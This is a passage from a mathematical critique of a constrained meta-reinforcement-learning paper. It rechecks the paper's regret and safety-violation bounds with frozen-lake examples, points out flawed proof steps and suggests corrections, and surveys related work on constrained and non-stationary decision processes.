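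Because of this cap, a learned start never has a worse guarantee than a uniform one in the long run. The cap also limits how much experience can help, since it can remove a divergence of at most log|A| from the bound, which is 1.39 on the lake with its four directions. To halve the worst-case bound of a uniform start, D² must be below a quarter of this, or about 0.35. Learning from other tasks does not change the factor |S||A|/(1 − γ)³. On the lake, a uniform start needs up to 284 million steps for the published bound to fall to 0.1. With D² = 0.056 and unlimited earlier tasks, the agent still needs about 11 million.

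### Whether the loss is strongly convex

The logarithmic regret in Lemma 1 depends on strong convexity. Khattar and colleagues state that the floor ϱ makes the divergence strongly convex in the action probabilities of the initial policy. With three or more actions, this is false whenever the optimal policy is deterministic.

Suppose the optimal policy always goes right from some tile. The divergence there is −log φ(right), which does not depend on how φ divides the remaining probability. If φ(right) = 0.5, the loss is 0.693 whether the other half is spread evenly over the other three directions or goes mostly to "left". The loss is constant between these two policies, so it is not strongly convex. With only two actions this problem does not arise, because φ(right) determines the other probability.

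Choices are usually deterministic. Constrained tasks can require some randomisation, but by a standard result, a task with one constraint has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

According to a footnote in the paper, the meta-learner adjusts the softmax numbers θ(s, a) instead of the probabilities. This only partly solves the problem. Adding the same amount to all the numbers in a state doesn't change the probabilities, so we can hold the sum of the numbers fixed. A short calculation shows that the curvature in each state is then at least ϱ times the state's visitation weight, even if the optimal policy is deterministic. But a robot that crosses the lake in six moves visits only 7 of the 16 tiles, so the other nine have zero weight and the loss is flat there. Strong convexity holds only if every task's optimal policy visits every state, for example because attempts can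 begin on any tile.

Even where strong convexity holds, the constant L²/μ can be large. For a single tile with visitation weight 1, four actions and ϱ = 0.01, the slope is at most L = √2 and the curvature is at least μ = 0.01, so L²/μ is 200. After 1,000 tasks, the learning term L²(log T + 1)/(μT) is still about 1.6, which is more than the 1.39 guaranteed by a uniform start without any learning.

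*Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandits* (2022) addresses a related obstacle to extending ARUBA to problems where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The distance measures in those problems can have unbounded slope near the edge of the decision set, so the earlier results do not apply and the paper uses a specialised analysis instead.

A different meta-learner seems to restore the log T/T rate for Lemma 1. Khodak and colleagues quote a theorem about *exp-concave* losses, which are losses f for which e^(−f) is concave. It covers exponentially weighted online optimisation, a method that averages over all possible decisions and gives more weight to those that would have done well so far. For these losses in d dimensions, the method's regret is at most d(1 + log(T + 1)), and the bound holds without a limit on their slope.

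The divergence fₜ meets this condition, by a check that neither paper makes. Apart from a constant factor, e raised to the power −fₜ(φ) is the product, over all states and actions, of φ(a | s) raised to the power νₜ(s)π*ₜ(a | s), where νₜ is the optimal policy's visitation distribution. These powers are non-negative and add up to 1. The product is therefore a weighted geometric mean, which is concave. The number of free probabilities is |S|(|A| − 1), so the regret is at most

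|S|(|A| − 1)(1 + log(T + 1)).

Averaging over all possible decisions is usually expensive in many dimensions, but here the average has an explicit formula:

φₜ₊₁(a | s) = ( 1 + Σ ν(s)π*(a | s) ) / ( |A| + Σ ν(s) ),

with both sums running over the t tasks so far. The meta-learner averages the past optimal policies by their visits, after adding one imaginary visit for each action. These additions keep every probability above zero, so the divergence is always finite and CRPO's guarantee applies without a fixed floor.

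For the single tile with four actions, the learning term after 1,000 tasks falls from 1.6 to 0.024. The whole lake has 48 free probabilities, and its learning term is 2.7 after 100 lakes, 0.38 after 1,000 and 0.05 after 10,000. So the theorem does not guarantee any benefit over a uniform start in the first hundred lakes, although the robot may well benefit in practice.

Khodak and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for plain averaging, even when the divergence is not convex. That result requires a bounded slope and past optimal decisions that lie inside the permitted set. Deterministic policies violate any floor on action probabilities, so the result does not apply directly.

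### Earlier work on constraints and learning across tasks

Khattar and colleagues published their paper at ICLR in 2023. In the conference record, they describe the framework as the first to handle the non-convexity and randomness of constrained decision processes while using the relations between tasks. This is narrower than a claim to be the first to combine safety, sequences of tasks and regret.

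Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) treat each task as a round of online learning in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*. Each task's policy parameters are a combination of a few shared building blocks. The learner updates the blocks and each task's coefficients, then projects the result back into a permitted region. They prove that regret over R rounds is of order √R for linearised losses and policies with Gaussian noise. They tested the method on ten versions each of a mass on a spring, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor.

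The safety constraints in that work are linear limits on the policy's parameters. The projection enforces them in every round, so they are never violated. This keeps the robot safe only if someone can specify in advance which parameters are safe. A limit on expected cost, such as the chance of falling into a hole, has no such simple form. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of distinct tasks, so it is useful when a fixed set of tasks keeps coming back but weak when every round brings a new one.

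*Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* (2021), by Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham, studies prediction problems in which the model must also be fair. The meta-learner gives the next task starting values for both the model and the penalties on unfairness. The paper proves sublinear bounds on both the loss regret and the violation of the fairness constraints. These constraints are long-term, so the model may break them in some rounds. The paper leaves satisfying them in every round as an open problem.

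A successor, *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024), handles changing environments by measuring performance over shorter intervals of τ rounds. Its bounds are of order √(τ log T) for regret and (τT log T)^(1/4) for violation. In both papers, the learner makes predictions that do not affect which states it encounters next.

*Online Constrained Meta-Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2023) comes closest to the framework of Khattar and colleagues. In both, tasks arrive one at a time and have limits on expected costs, but Xu and Zhu take the expectations over a fixed distribution of data, as in image classification or imitation learning. Their agent gets only a small training set for each task.

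Xu and Zhu argue against learning a starting point when constraints matter, because a few gradient steps can leave the agent far from satisfying them. Their agent instead solves each task completely, minimising the training loss plus a penalty for moving away from a learned reference point, while satisfying all constraints on the training data. Any violation then comes from differences between the training data and the full distribution. They bound this violation and the loss of performance, and show that the part due to an imperfect reference point shrinks as 1/√T.

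They also use the names TAOG and TACV but define them more strictly. A task's gap or violation counts as zero if it is negative, so good tasks cannot make up for bad ones. For the three lakes with expected costs of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.28, their TACV would be 0.017 instead of 0.01. Later work, such as that of Ni and Kamgarpour, gave guarantees for a single new decision task rather than an average.

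## When the optimal policies are unknown

Lemma 1 assumes that the meta-learner has access to each task's optimal policy and visitation distribution, but in practice both are unknown. After M updates, CRPO returns a policy π̂ₜ that is only roughly optimal and may slightly exceed a cost threshold, along with the trajectories the agent produced while learning. The meta-learner estimates its loss from these, and Khattar and colleagues bound the effect of the errors.

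### The practical algorithm

Algorithm 1 in their paper repeats three operations for each task:

1. The agent runs CRPO from the initial policy φₜ and returns π̂ₜ.
2. The meta-learner uses the logged trajectories to estimate how often π̂ₜ visits each state. Write ν̂ₜ for the estimate.
3. The meta-learner takes one or more gradient steps on the estimated loss f̂ₜ(φ), which is the average of KL(π̂ₜ | φ) over states, weighted by ν̂ₜ. The result is the next initial policy, φₜ₊₁. A parallel update sets the next learning rate.

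The estimated loss has the same form as the true loss fₜ, with the returned policy π̂ₜ in place of the optimal one. Each gradient step moves the initial policy towards π̂ₜ, and moves it further in states that π̂ₜ visits often. For the frozen lake, Khattar and colleagues instead set the initial policy directly to the visit-weighted average of the past returned policies.

### Estimating visits from old data

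The meta-learner cannot simply count visits in the log, because M different policies generated it and most of them are not π̂ₜ. The classic correction weights each trajectory by a product of ratios, one per step. Each ratio is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. Suppose the target policy picks one direction with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, while the data come from a uniform policy. Each step then contributes a factor of 2.8 or 0.4. After six steps the weight can range from 0.004 to 482, and a few heavily weighted trajectories dominate the estimate. Khattar and colleagues avoid per-step ratios because of this variance.

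They use a method from *DualDICE* (2019) instead. For each pair of state and action, it estimates a single ratio,

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

where d^π is the discounted share of time the target policy spends on that pair and d^D is the pair's share of the data. If going right from some tile makes up 5% of the target policy's time and 2% of the data, the ratio is 2.5. Multiplying the data's shares by these ratios recovers the target policy's visits.

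The method finds the ratios by minimising an objective over functions z(s, a):

½ E[ x(s, a)² ] − (1 − γ) E[ z(s₀, a₀) ], with x(s, a) = z(s, a) − γ E[ z(s′, a′) ].

The pair (s, a) comes from the data, s′ is the state that follows it, and a′ is an action the target policy would take there. The pair (s₀, a₀) is a starting state and the target policy's action in it. At the minimum, x(s, a) equals w(s, a). To see why, follow the target policy from the start and add up the discounted values of x. Everything cancels except z(s₀, a₀), so the right-hand term of the objective is the average of x over the target policy's visits. The whole objective is then the sum, over all pairs, of

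½ d^D x² − d^π x,

and each of these terms is smallest at x = d^π/d^D. In the example, 0.01x² − 0.05x is smallest at x = 2.5.

The calculation does not use the policies that produced the data, so their number does not matter. But it assumes that the data include every pair the target policy uses, with ratios below some fixed limit.

Estimated ratios can be negative, even though true ratios cannot. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports some negative estimates from DualDICE in its experiments. If a state's total weight were negative, the gradient step in Algorithm 1 would push the initial policy away from π̂ₜ in that state. The proofs of Khattar and colleagues also rely on non-negative weights. A simple remedy would be to set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

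### Three sources of error

The estimated loss differs from the true one for three reasons:

- **Visitation gap:** π̂ₜ visits different states from the optimal policy.
- **Estimation error:** DualDICE estimates the visits of π̂ₜ imperfectly.
- **Policy gap:** π̂ₜ acts differently from the optimal policy in the same state.

Suppose the optimal policy goes right from a tile with probability 0.7 and π̂ₜ does so with probability 0.6, and both split the remaining probability evenly among the other actions. Their divergences from a uniform initial policy are 0.446 and 0.274. The optimal policy spends 0.10 of its time on this tile and π̂ₜ spends 0.08, but DualDICE estimates the second figure as 0.09. The tile then adds 0.10 × 0.446 ≈ 0.045 to the true loss but only 0.09 × 0.274 ≈ 0.025 to the estimated loss. The visitation gap contributes 0.009 to this difference of 0.020, the estimation error contributes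 −0.004, and the policy gap contributes 0.015.

Theorem 3.1 bounds the three parts separately and adds them up. For every permitted initial policy φ, the true and estimated losses differ by at most εₜ, the *inexactness* of task t, which is of order

h(1/√M) + 1/√M + √ε_opt + √ε_approx.

The last two terms come from DualDICE. The approximation error ε_approx arises when the functions it searches over do not include the right one, and the optimisation error ε_opt arises when its solver stops early. Khattar and colleagues note that a neural network can reduce the approximation error but is harder to optimise. With K steps of stochastic gradient descent, the optimisation error falls as 1/K. More policy updates on the task reduce neither error. On the lake, a table with one entry for each of the 64 state-action pairs would remove the approximation error.

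The floor ϱ on action probabilities also matters here because it caps the divergence, which limits how much an error in the estimated visits can change the loss. Khattar and colleagues expect a version of their method for unconstrained tasks to need the floor too.

### From a small loss to a nearby policy

The function h appears because CRPO's guarantee is about performance, while Theorem 3.1 needs π̂ₜ to be close to an optimal policy. A policy can perform almost optimally without being close to an optimal policy. If one route across the lake earns a reward of 1.00 and another earns 0.99, a robot on the worse route loses only 0.01, although it takes almost none of the optimal policy's actions.

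To bound a policy's distance from the optimum using its loss of reward, the proof requires the loss to increase at some minimum rate as the policy moves away from the optimum. The *Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) inequality*, which is unrelated to the KL divergence, guarantees this. It provides an increasing function h, with h(0) = 0, such that the slope at a point near the optimum with loss u is at least 1/h′(u).

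If we plot h(u) instead of u, the slope is therefore at least 1 everywhere near the optimum. A downhill path that starts at height h(u) then reaches the bottom within a distance of h(u), so an optimal point lies within that distance.

The shape of the loss near the optimum determines h. In the table, x is the distance from the optimum, and the loss of reward is taken to be exactly 1/√M.

| Loss at distance x | h(u) | Distance when M = 10⁸ | Increase in M that halves the distance |
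|---|---|---|---|
| x | u | 0.0001 | 4 times |
| x² | √u | 0.01 | 16 times |
| x⁴ | u^(1/4) | 0.1 | 256 times |
| e^(−1/x) | 1/log(1/u) | 0.11 | 100 million times |

A function with infinitely many ripples near its minimum can violate the inequality, because it can have flat spots at losses arbitrarily close to zero. Assumption 2 excludes such functions by requiring the expected reward, the expected costs and the policy formula to be *definable in an o-minimal structure*. Such a structure is a family of sets and functions closed under operations such as addition and composition, in which every set on the number line consists of finitely many intervals and points. The wave sin(1/x) is not definable, because it crosses zero infinitely often near x = 0. Polynomials and exponentials are definable, and Khattar and colleagues argue that practically all functions in real applications are too, including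 deep neural networks.

The assumption always holds for a finite task with softmax policies, because expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities and the softmax formula adds only exponentials.

Definability guarantees that some h exists but does not limit how slowly it shrinks. The case in the last row of the table is definable too. Theorem 3.1 therefore shows that the policy and visitation gaps vanish as M grows, but it does not give a number of updates sufficient for a given accuracy. Each task also has its own h, so a uniform guarantee over a long sequence of tasks needs one h that works for all of them.

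### Two doubtful steps in the proof

The returned policy π̂ₜ may violate the constraints, so the proof cannot start a downhill path from it inside the permitted set. The proof therefore raises each threshold by an amount of order 1/√M, which is enough to admit π̂ₜ. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality then bounds the distance from π̂ₜ to the best policy under the raised thresholds, and a separate argument bounds the distance from that policy to the best one under the original thresholds. Both distances are between the softmax parameters θ(s, a), not between probabilities. Each argument has a problem that the paper does not discuss.

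Suppose the optimal policy always goes right from some tile, and the softmax parameters for the other three directions are zero. The parameter for "right" must be 5.7 to give a probability of 0.99 and 10.3 to give 0.9999, and no finite value gives a probability of 1. Since no finite parameters represent the optimal policy, the distance to its parameters is undefined. Most choices in an optimal policy are deterministic like this one.

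The inequality does not solve this problem. It holds only where the loss is below a limit, and that limit may shrink as the parameters grow. The proof assumes for simplicity that the loss at π̂ₜ is below the limit. But in this example, the slope for large θ is about the same size as the loss u, so h′(u) would have to be at least about 1/u. The area under 1/u near zero is infinite, so no h with h(0) = 0 can make the inequality hold for all large parameters, which are exactly those of the near-optimal policies.

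One way to avoid the infinity is to compare the agent with the best policy whose parameters stay within a fixed bound, if some such policy meets the constraints. CRPO's single-task bound holds for any comparison policy that meets the constraints, so the only drawback is that the new comparison policy has a slightly lower reward. Measuring distances between probabilities also avoids the infinity, but the proof would then need a growth condition in terms of probabilities.

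To compare the two sets of thresholds, the proof treats the optimal parameters as a function of the thresholds. Because this function is definable, it can be split into finitely many smooth pieces. The next step is the claim that every smooth function on a bounded set is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. A counterexample is √x, which is smooth for x between 0 and 1 but has a slope that grows without limit near 0. Between x = 0 and x = 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in x. The appendix defines "smooth" to include bounded derivatives, but the theorem about definable functions does not guarantee pieces that are smooth in that sense.

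In the lake example, suppose the robot's first move decides between the short route, with an expected cost of 0.4, and the long route, with 0.1. If the threshold d is between these costs, the best policy takes the short route with probability q = (d − 0.1)/0.3, and the softmax numbers for the two moves must differ by log(q/(1 − q)). Raising the threshold by 0.0003 changes this difference by about 0.004 at d = 0.25, but by 0.69 at d = 0.1003. The slope of the difference with respect to d becomes infinite as d approaches 0.1.

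The direct fix is to assume that the optimal parameters are a Lipschitz function of the thresholds near the thresholds' actual values. The parameters must also vary continuously, which the paper's argument establishes only when the optimum is unique and the parameters stay bounded. A weaker assumption would still give a theorem, but with a slower rate. For example, if the parameters change like the square root of the change in the thresholds, the 1/√M term for this step becomes M^(−1/4).

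The proof also makes a smaller error in the policy gap, bounding the effect of changing the returned policy with a constant that applies to changes in the initial policy. KL(p | q) has infinite slope in p wherever p is zero, so the correct bound for a change of size δ is of order δ log(1/δ), which adds only a logarithmic factor.

### A rate for finite tasks

For finite tasks, an argument that the paper does not use avoids both problems and replaces h with an explicit rate. The argument represents each policy by μ(s, a) = ν(s)π(a | s), the discounted share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s. Finding the best μ is a linear program, because expected reward and cost are linear in μ, and so are the constraints that the transition probabilities place on μ.

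By Hoffman's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, the distance from any μ to the nearest optimal one is at most

H × (loss of reward + total excess cost),

where H is a constant for the task. CRPO's guarantee makes both quantities of order 1/√M. That guarantee is about expected reward, so a run that earns more than the optimum by exceeding a threshold could offset one that earns less. In a linear program, however, the extra reward is at most proportional to the excess cost, so the rate does not change.

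The loss fₜ(φ) depends on the optimal policy only through μ, and it changes by at most order δ log(1/δ) when μ changes by δ. Therefore, for fixed H and ϱ, the visitation gap and the policy gap together are at most of order log M/√M. The argument does not use the softmax parameters, so it holds even if they are infinite.

When there are several optimal policies, the distance here is to the nearest one. The single-task bound still applies because it holds for each of them.

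The published proof also covers only finite states and actions, so this argument is no less general. Neither applies to the half-cheetah, whose states are continuous.

H can be large. In the example with routes that earn 1.00 and 0.99, a robot that takes the worse route with probability q loses 0.01q, so q is 100 times the loss. A guarantee that the loss is at most 0.01 gives no information about which route the robot takes. If a sequence contains tasks whose alternatives get ever closer in reward, H has no upper limit, and no single M makes the inexactness small on all of them.

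### Learning from estimated losses

The meta-learner now runs online gradient descent on f̂ₜ, but its regret depends on the true losses fₜ. Write E_T = ε₁ + … + ε_T for the total inexactness. With step sizes of order 1/√T, Khattar and colleagues prove that the regret against the best fixed initial policy is of order

√T + E_T (Lemma 2).

A tangent line to a convex function never rises above its graph. If f̂ₜ is within εₜ of fₜ everywhere, a line through a point on the graph of fₜ with the slope of f̂ₜ there can rise above fₜ by at most 2εₜ. The usual proof for gradient descent then works with an extra error term for each task. It gives √T instead of the log T in Lemma 1, but it requires only convexity, not the doubtful assumption of strong convexity.

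The main result for the practical algorithm, Theorem 3.2, bounds both the TAOG and the TACV by a quantity of order

(1/√M)·√( 1/√T + E_T/T + D̂² ).

Here D̂² is the *empirical task similarity*, the smallest average of the estimated losses f̂ₜ(φ) that any single initial policy φ can achieve. It replaces D², which depends on the unknown optimal policies.

A shorter proof than the published one is possible. Let R be the meta-learner's ordinary regret on the estimated losses. Since the true and estimated losses differ by at most εₜ on each task,

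(1/T) Σ fₜ(φₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σ f̂ₜ(φₜ) + E_T/T ≤ D̂² + R/T + E_T/T.

We get the theorem by substituting this into the average of the single-task bounds and balancing the two terms as before. The inexactness enters once in this derivation and at least twice in the published proof.

This version also works with any online learner. For example, the visit-weighted average with one imaginary visit per action has regret of order |S||A| log T on the estimated losses, as long as the estimated weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The learning term then improves from 1/√T to |S||A| log T/T once there are enough tasks. This rule sets no fixed lower bound on action probabilities, and the smallest can fall roughly as 1/T, so the constants inside εₜ grow with log T. The rule is close to the one Khattar and colleagues ran on the frozen lake.

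The theorem's proof gives the correct learning rate for an implementation. The formal statement in the appendix inverts the factor |S||A|/(1 − γ)³, which makes the rate 64,000 times too large on the lake. The correct rate also depends on E_T and D̂², which nobody knows before the last task. Lemma 1's safety claim still has the same problem, because CRPO's tolerance depends on a divergence that is unknown when the task starts.

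### What more tasks cannot fix

E_T is a sum over tasks, so E_T/T is the average inexactness per task. This average depends on how well the agent solves each task and how well DualDICE estimates the visits. It falls as M grows, down to a level set by the DualDICE errors, but more tasks alone do not reduce it. Khattar and colleagues point out that a good initial policy can help indirectly if it lets the agent get close to the optimum in a few steps.

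Suppose the average inexactness is 0.05 and D̂² is 0.056. After very many tasks, the bound is proportional to √0.106 instead of √0.056, so it is 38% larger than with exact losses. More tasks do not remove this difference.

The paper's introduction has E_T/√T in place of 1/√T + E_T/T, and a later remark has a similar expression, but the theorem and its proof both have E_T/T. With an inexactness of 0.05 on each of 10,000 tasks, E_T is 500, so E_T/T is 0.05 but E_T/√T is 5. In the introduction's version, the guarantee would get worse as the number of tasks grew.

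The empirical similarity can also be misleading by itself. In the earlier one-state example, "right" is best on half the tasks and "down" on the other half, so D² = 0.693. If the agent starts from a uniform policy over the two actions and makes only a few small updates, every returned policy is still nearly uniform, so D̂² is close to zero. The bound remains valid because the inexactness is about 0.693. In general, D² and D̂² differ by at most E_T/T if both use the same set of initial policies. But the meta-learner can compute only D̂², since the inexactness depends on the optimal policies, which it does not have. A low D̂² is therefore evidence of similar tasks only if there is separate reason to think that the agent came close to solving them.

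## Changing tasks and learning rates set from experience

The bounds so far compare the meta-learner with the best single initial policy for all T tasks. They also rely on a learning rate for CRPO that is computed from totals known only after the last task. Khattar and colleagues remove both restrictions and report a faster rate. The algebra does not support the faster rate, but most of their other results hold.

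### When one starting policy is a poor comparator

In a version of the one-state example with 1,000 tasks, "right" is best on 90% of the first 500 and "down" is best on 90% of the last 500. Over the whole sequence, each action is best half the time, so D² is 0.693, the same as for tasks with nothing in common. But a start that favors "right" in the first half and "down" in the second has an average divergence of only 0.325.

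To allow for such changes, Khattar and colleagues compare the meta-learner with a sequence of initial policies ψ₁, …, ψ_T, one for each task. The *task-relatedness* is their average divergence,

V² = (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(ψₜ).

If all the ψₜ equal the best fixed start, V² is the same as D². Letting them move can only lower it, and V² is zero if each ψₜ is the task's own optimal policy. A small V² therefore means little unless the ψₜ also move slowly. The path length P_T and the *squared path length* S_T measure this movement:

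P_T = Σ ‖ψₜ − ψₜ₋₁‖ and S_T = Σ ‖ψₜ − ψₜ₋₁‖².

If the comparison policy moves by 1/√T before each of T tasks, the path length (the sum of the moves) is about √T, and the squared path length (the sum of the squared moves) is about 1. With 10,000 tasks, each move is 0.01 and the totals are about 100 and 1. A single jump of length 1 adds 1 to both totals, so the squared path length is much smaller than the path length only when the policy drifts gradually.

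### Dynamic regret with inexact losses

Lemma 3 bounds the meta-learner's dynamic regret when it runs gradient descent on estimated losses. The bound is of order

min( S_T + E_T, P_T + Ẽ_T ),

where E_T is the total inexactness from before and Ẽ_T adds up the square roots √εₜ instead. With an inexactness of 0.05 per task, E_T/T is 0.05 and Ẽ_T/T is 0.22.

The proof tracks the distance between the initial policy and the best start for the current task. After each task, the gradient updates halve the square of this distance, up to an estimation error, and the next task then changes the best start. Because the contribution of earlier distances shrinks geometrically, the sum of all the distances is at most a constant times the total movement of the best start, plus the errors.

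One difference between the lemma in the main text and its full version in the appendix is the number of gradient steps per task. The main text has one, but the proof needs enough to halve the squared distance. For a single tile with ϱ = 0.01, where the curvature may be as low as 0.01, that takes about 70 steps. These steps reuse the same estimated loss, so they need no new interaction with the task.

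The other difference matters more. The S_T bound has an extra term,

(1/(2β)) Σ ‖∇fₜ(ψₜ)‖²,

where β is a free positive constant that also multiplies S_T and E_T. The gradient is zero if ψₜ lies strictly inside the permitted set. But if the optimal policy always goes right, the best permitted start is at the edge, where the floor ϱ stops it, and the gradient there is not zero. The extra term then grows in proportion to T. A calculation not in the paper shows the consequence. The best choice of β gives a bound of order √(T(S_T + E_T)), up to the effect of the first start, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is never of smaller order than the path length. In the example of gradual drift, the guarantee is therefore of order √T, not 1.

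### Which comparison sequences the bound covers

Lemma 3 is stated for any comparison sequence, but its proof requires each ψₜ to be the best permitted start for its own task. Suppose right and down are each best on half the tasks, in random order. Gradient descent with a constant step size keeps moving towards whichever action was best on the last task, so its average loss stays above that of a uniform start by a constant amount. Its regret against the uniform start therefore grows in proportion to T, even though a fixed start has zero path length.

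With each task's own best start as the comparator, V² is close to zero whatever the tasks are, and only the path length reflects how much they differ. Trading one off against the other requires a different regret bound, such as the one in Martin Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of gradient descent. With step sizes of order 1/√T, the regret against any sequence is of order √T(1 + P_T), assuming only convexity. Estimation errors add at most 2E_T, by the same argument as for a fixed start.

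The table applies this to the 1,000 tasks above, assuming exact losses and random order within each half. The last column shows the regret per task, omitting constants.

| Comparison sequence | V² | P_T | (1 + P_T)/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed start | 0.693 | 0 | 0.03 |
| One switch after task 500 | 0.325 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| Each task's own best start, with a floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | about 250 | 7.9 |

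A single switch gives the smallest total. The meta-learner does not need the time of the switch, because the comparison sequence appears only in the analysis.

### Two learners in parallel

The learning rate could be part of the same decision as the initial policy, but Khodak and colleagues found it easier to separate them, and Khattar and colleagues do the same. One learner, INIT, picks initial policies using the losses fₜ. The other, SIM, picks learning rates κ using the single-task bound with the initial policy already fixed:

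gₜ(κ) = 2fₜ(φₜ)/(κM) + aκ + b/√M, where a = 4|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

The last term represents the critic's errors. A much smaller critic term, proportional to κ/√M, is omitted. When recent tasks had solutions close to their starting policies, fₜ(φₜ) is small and SIM lowers the learning rate.

The analysis compares the learners with their benchmarks one at a time. SIM's regret, R_rate, is the extra loss from its changing learning rates compared with any single rate κ. Once κ is fixed, the loss depends on the initial policy only through 2fₜ/(κM), so INIT's dynamic regret, R_init, enters with the same factor. The result is Theorem 3.3. For every κ and every comparison sequence that INIT's regret bound covers, the TAOG and TACV are both at most

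R_rate/T + 2B/(κM) + aκ + b/√M, with B = V̂² + (R_init + E_T)/T,

apart from a small extra critic term in the TACV. Here V̂² is the task-relatedness computed from estimated losses. The published statement omits the factor 2 and a division by M, since its loss for each task is M times the single-task bound.

SIM needs a lower limit on the learning rate, because gₜ becomes infinitely steep as κ approaches zero. It is enough for the limit and the range of rates to be of order 1/√M, which makes R_rate/T of order 1/√(MT) + E_T/(T√M). The paper's bound for exact losses, 1/(M√T), shrinks faster, but it treats a slope that grows with M as a constant. The limit also means that once B falls below a certain value, greater task similarity no longer improves the guarantee. Khodak and colleagues handle the steepness in their convex problems by adding a small penalty on low rates. With exponentially weighted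 online optimisation, their learner then has regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

### Checking the faster rate

Corollary 1 applies Theorem 3.3 to gradient descent for both learners. Khattar and colleagues summarise the result as a rate of order 1/(M^(3/4)·√T), compared with the earlier 1/√M, and credit the adaptive learning rate for the improvement.

The minimisation over κ is short enough to redo. Only two terms depend on κ, apart from R_rate, which the bound above covers for the whole range. As in the single-task bound, the best choice makes 2B/(κM) and aκ equal:

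κ = √(2B/(aM)).

Their sum is then

2√(2aB/M) = √( 32|S||A|B / ((1 − γ)³M) ).

The leading term is therefore of order

(1/√M)·√( V̂² + (R_init + E_T)/T ).

This bound is the same as the earlier one for a fixed start, including the constant 32, except that V̂² replaces D̂². The contribution of R_init shrinks with more tasks, but V̂² is not multiplied by 1/√T, and the power of M is unchanged.

The published proof goes wrong in three places:

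- It adds up the divergences over all T tasks but counts the term aκ only once. The resulting learning rate is too large by a factor of √T, which is 100 after 10,000 tasks.
- It replaces √(1/(M + √M)) by M^(−1/4). For M = 10,000 the true value is about 0.01, and the replacement is 0.1.
- It puts √a in the denominator of the result, although the minimum has it in the numerator. The published bound would thus get better as the number of states grows.

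A small example confirms that the published rate cannot be correct. Suppose the actions right and down are each best on half the tasks, in random order, no constraint is active, and always taking the wrong action lowers the reward by g. CRPO returns the policy from a randomly chosen one of its M steps, so with probability 1/M it returns the initial policy, which takes the wrong action half the time on average. The expected TAOG is therefore at least g/(2M), however many tasks came before. But with an exact critic and exact losses for the meta-learner, the published bound would fall to zero as T grows.

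The corrected rate also matches the convex theory, in which an average regret of order V√m over m decisions is V/√m per decision. The proof by Khodak and colleagues keeps the sum over tasks that the later proof drops.

The correction changes a comparison in the paper's appendix. Khattar and colleagues compare their result with work by Kwon and colleagues (2021) on *latent* decision processes, in which each episode comes from one of several unknown tasks. They calculate that the average regret in that work is of order 1/√M and does not shrink as the number of tasks T grows, and they present their own bound's decline with T as an advantage. The corrected bound also levels off at order 1/√M, so its remaining advantage is the factor V̂.

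The method still needs no advance knowledge of how similar the tasks are. The formal statement gives SIM a step size that depends on the best learning rate in hindsight, but one based on the width of the permitted range also works. With Zinkevich's regret bound for INIT, the guarantee also covers drifting tasks, but the earlier problem with CRPO's tolerance on cost remains.

### Errors that similarity does not reduce

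The term b/√M comes from errors in the critic's estimated action values. It does not depend on the initial policy or the similarity of the tasks, and Corollary 1 omits it. On the lake it is large. The single-task analysis multiplies the critic's average error by (3 + (1 − γ)²)/(1 − γ)² = 301, and then by 2, because as few as half the steps may be reward steps. Xu and colleagues require the critic to be accurate to within √((1 − γ)|S||A|/M) ≈ 2.53/√M, so the product is about 1,520/√M. The published constants give only 301/√M because they omit the factors 2 and 2.53.

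Learning a good start therefore helps less than the leading term suggests. On the lake, once T is large enough for R_init/T and E_T/T to be negligible, the leading term falls by 80%, from 1,685/√M at the largest possible divergence of 1.39 to 339/√M at a divergence of 0.056. Adding the critic term to both gives totals of about 3,210/√M and 1,860/√M, a reduction of only 42%.

More critic samples per policy update would lower the critic term. Xu and colleagues use somewhat more than M critic iterations per update. By the same analysis, making the error ten times smaller takes at least 100 times as many iterations. The critic term would then be about 152/√M, and the better start would reduce the total by 73%. The agent has to collect these samples on the new task, so the guarantee requires more interaction than the number of updates M indicates.

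### Drift in other constrained problems

Khattar and colleagues suggest non-stationary environments as a topic for future work. A separate literature covers a single constrained task whose rewards, costs or transition probabilities change from episode to episode. In that setting, the agent is not told when a new task begins and has no fixed period to practice on it.

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let all three change. They measure drift by the total change in the environment, B_Δ, plus the total change in successive optimal policies, B_*, which is a path length. Their algorithm restarts its estimates periodically to discard outdated data. If some policy has a known margin ξ in every episode, both the dynamic regret and the violation over K episodes are of order

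(1/ξ)·K^(2/3)·(B_Δ + B_*)^(1/3),

apart from factors for the size of the task. With J abrupt changes, the average per episode falls as (J/K)^(1/3), which is 0.1 for ten changes in 10,000 episodes. The algorithm has to know limits on the drift in advance. Although Ding and Lavaei speak of "safe exploration", good episodes can cancel bad ones in their violation measure.

If the margin is unknown, the other condition requires knowing how much the constraints drift between restarts. A parameter then trades reward against safety. Regret grows as K^(2/3) and violation as K^(5/6) at one end of the parameter's range, and both grow as K^(3/4) at the other end.

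*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves sublinear regret and zero violation for methods that do not build a model of the environment. It also gives a general approach that does not require the amount of drift to be known in advance. Its violation measure also allows cancellation, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*.

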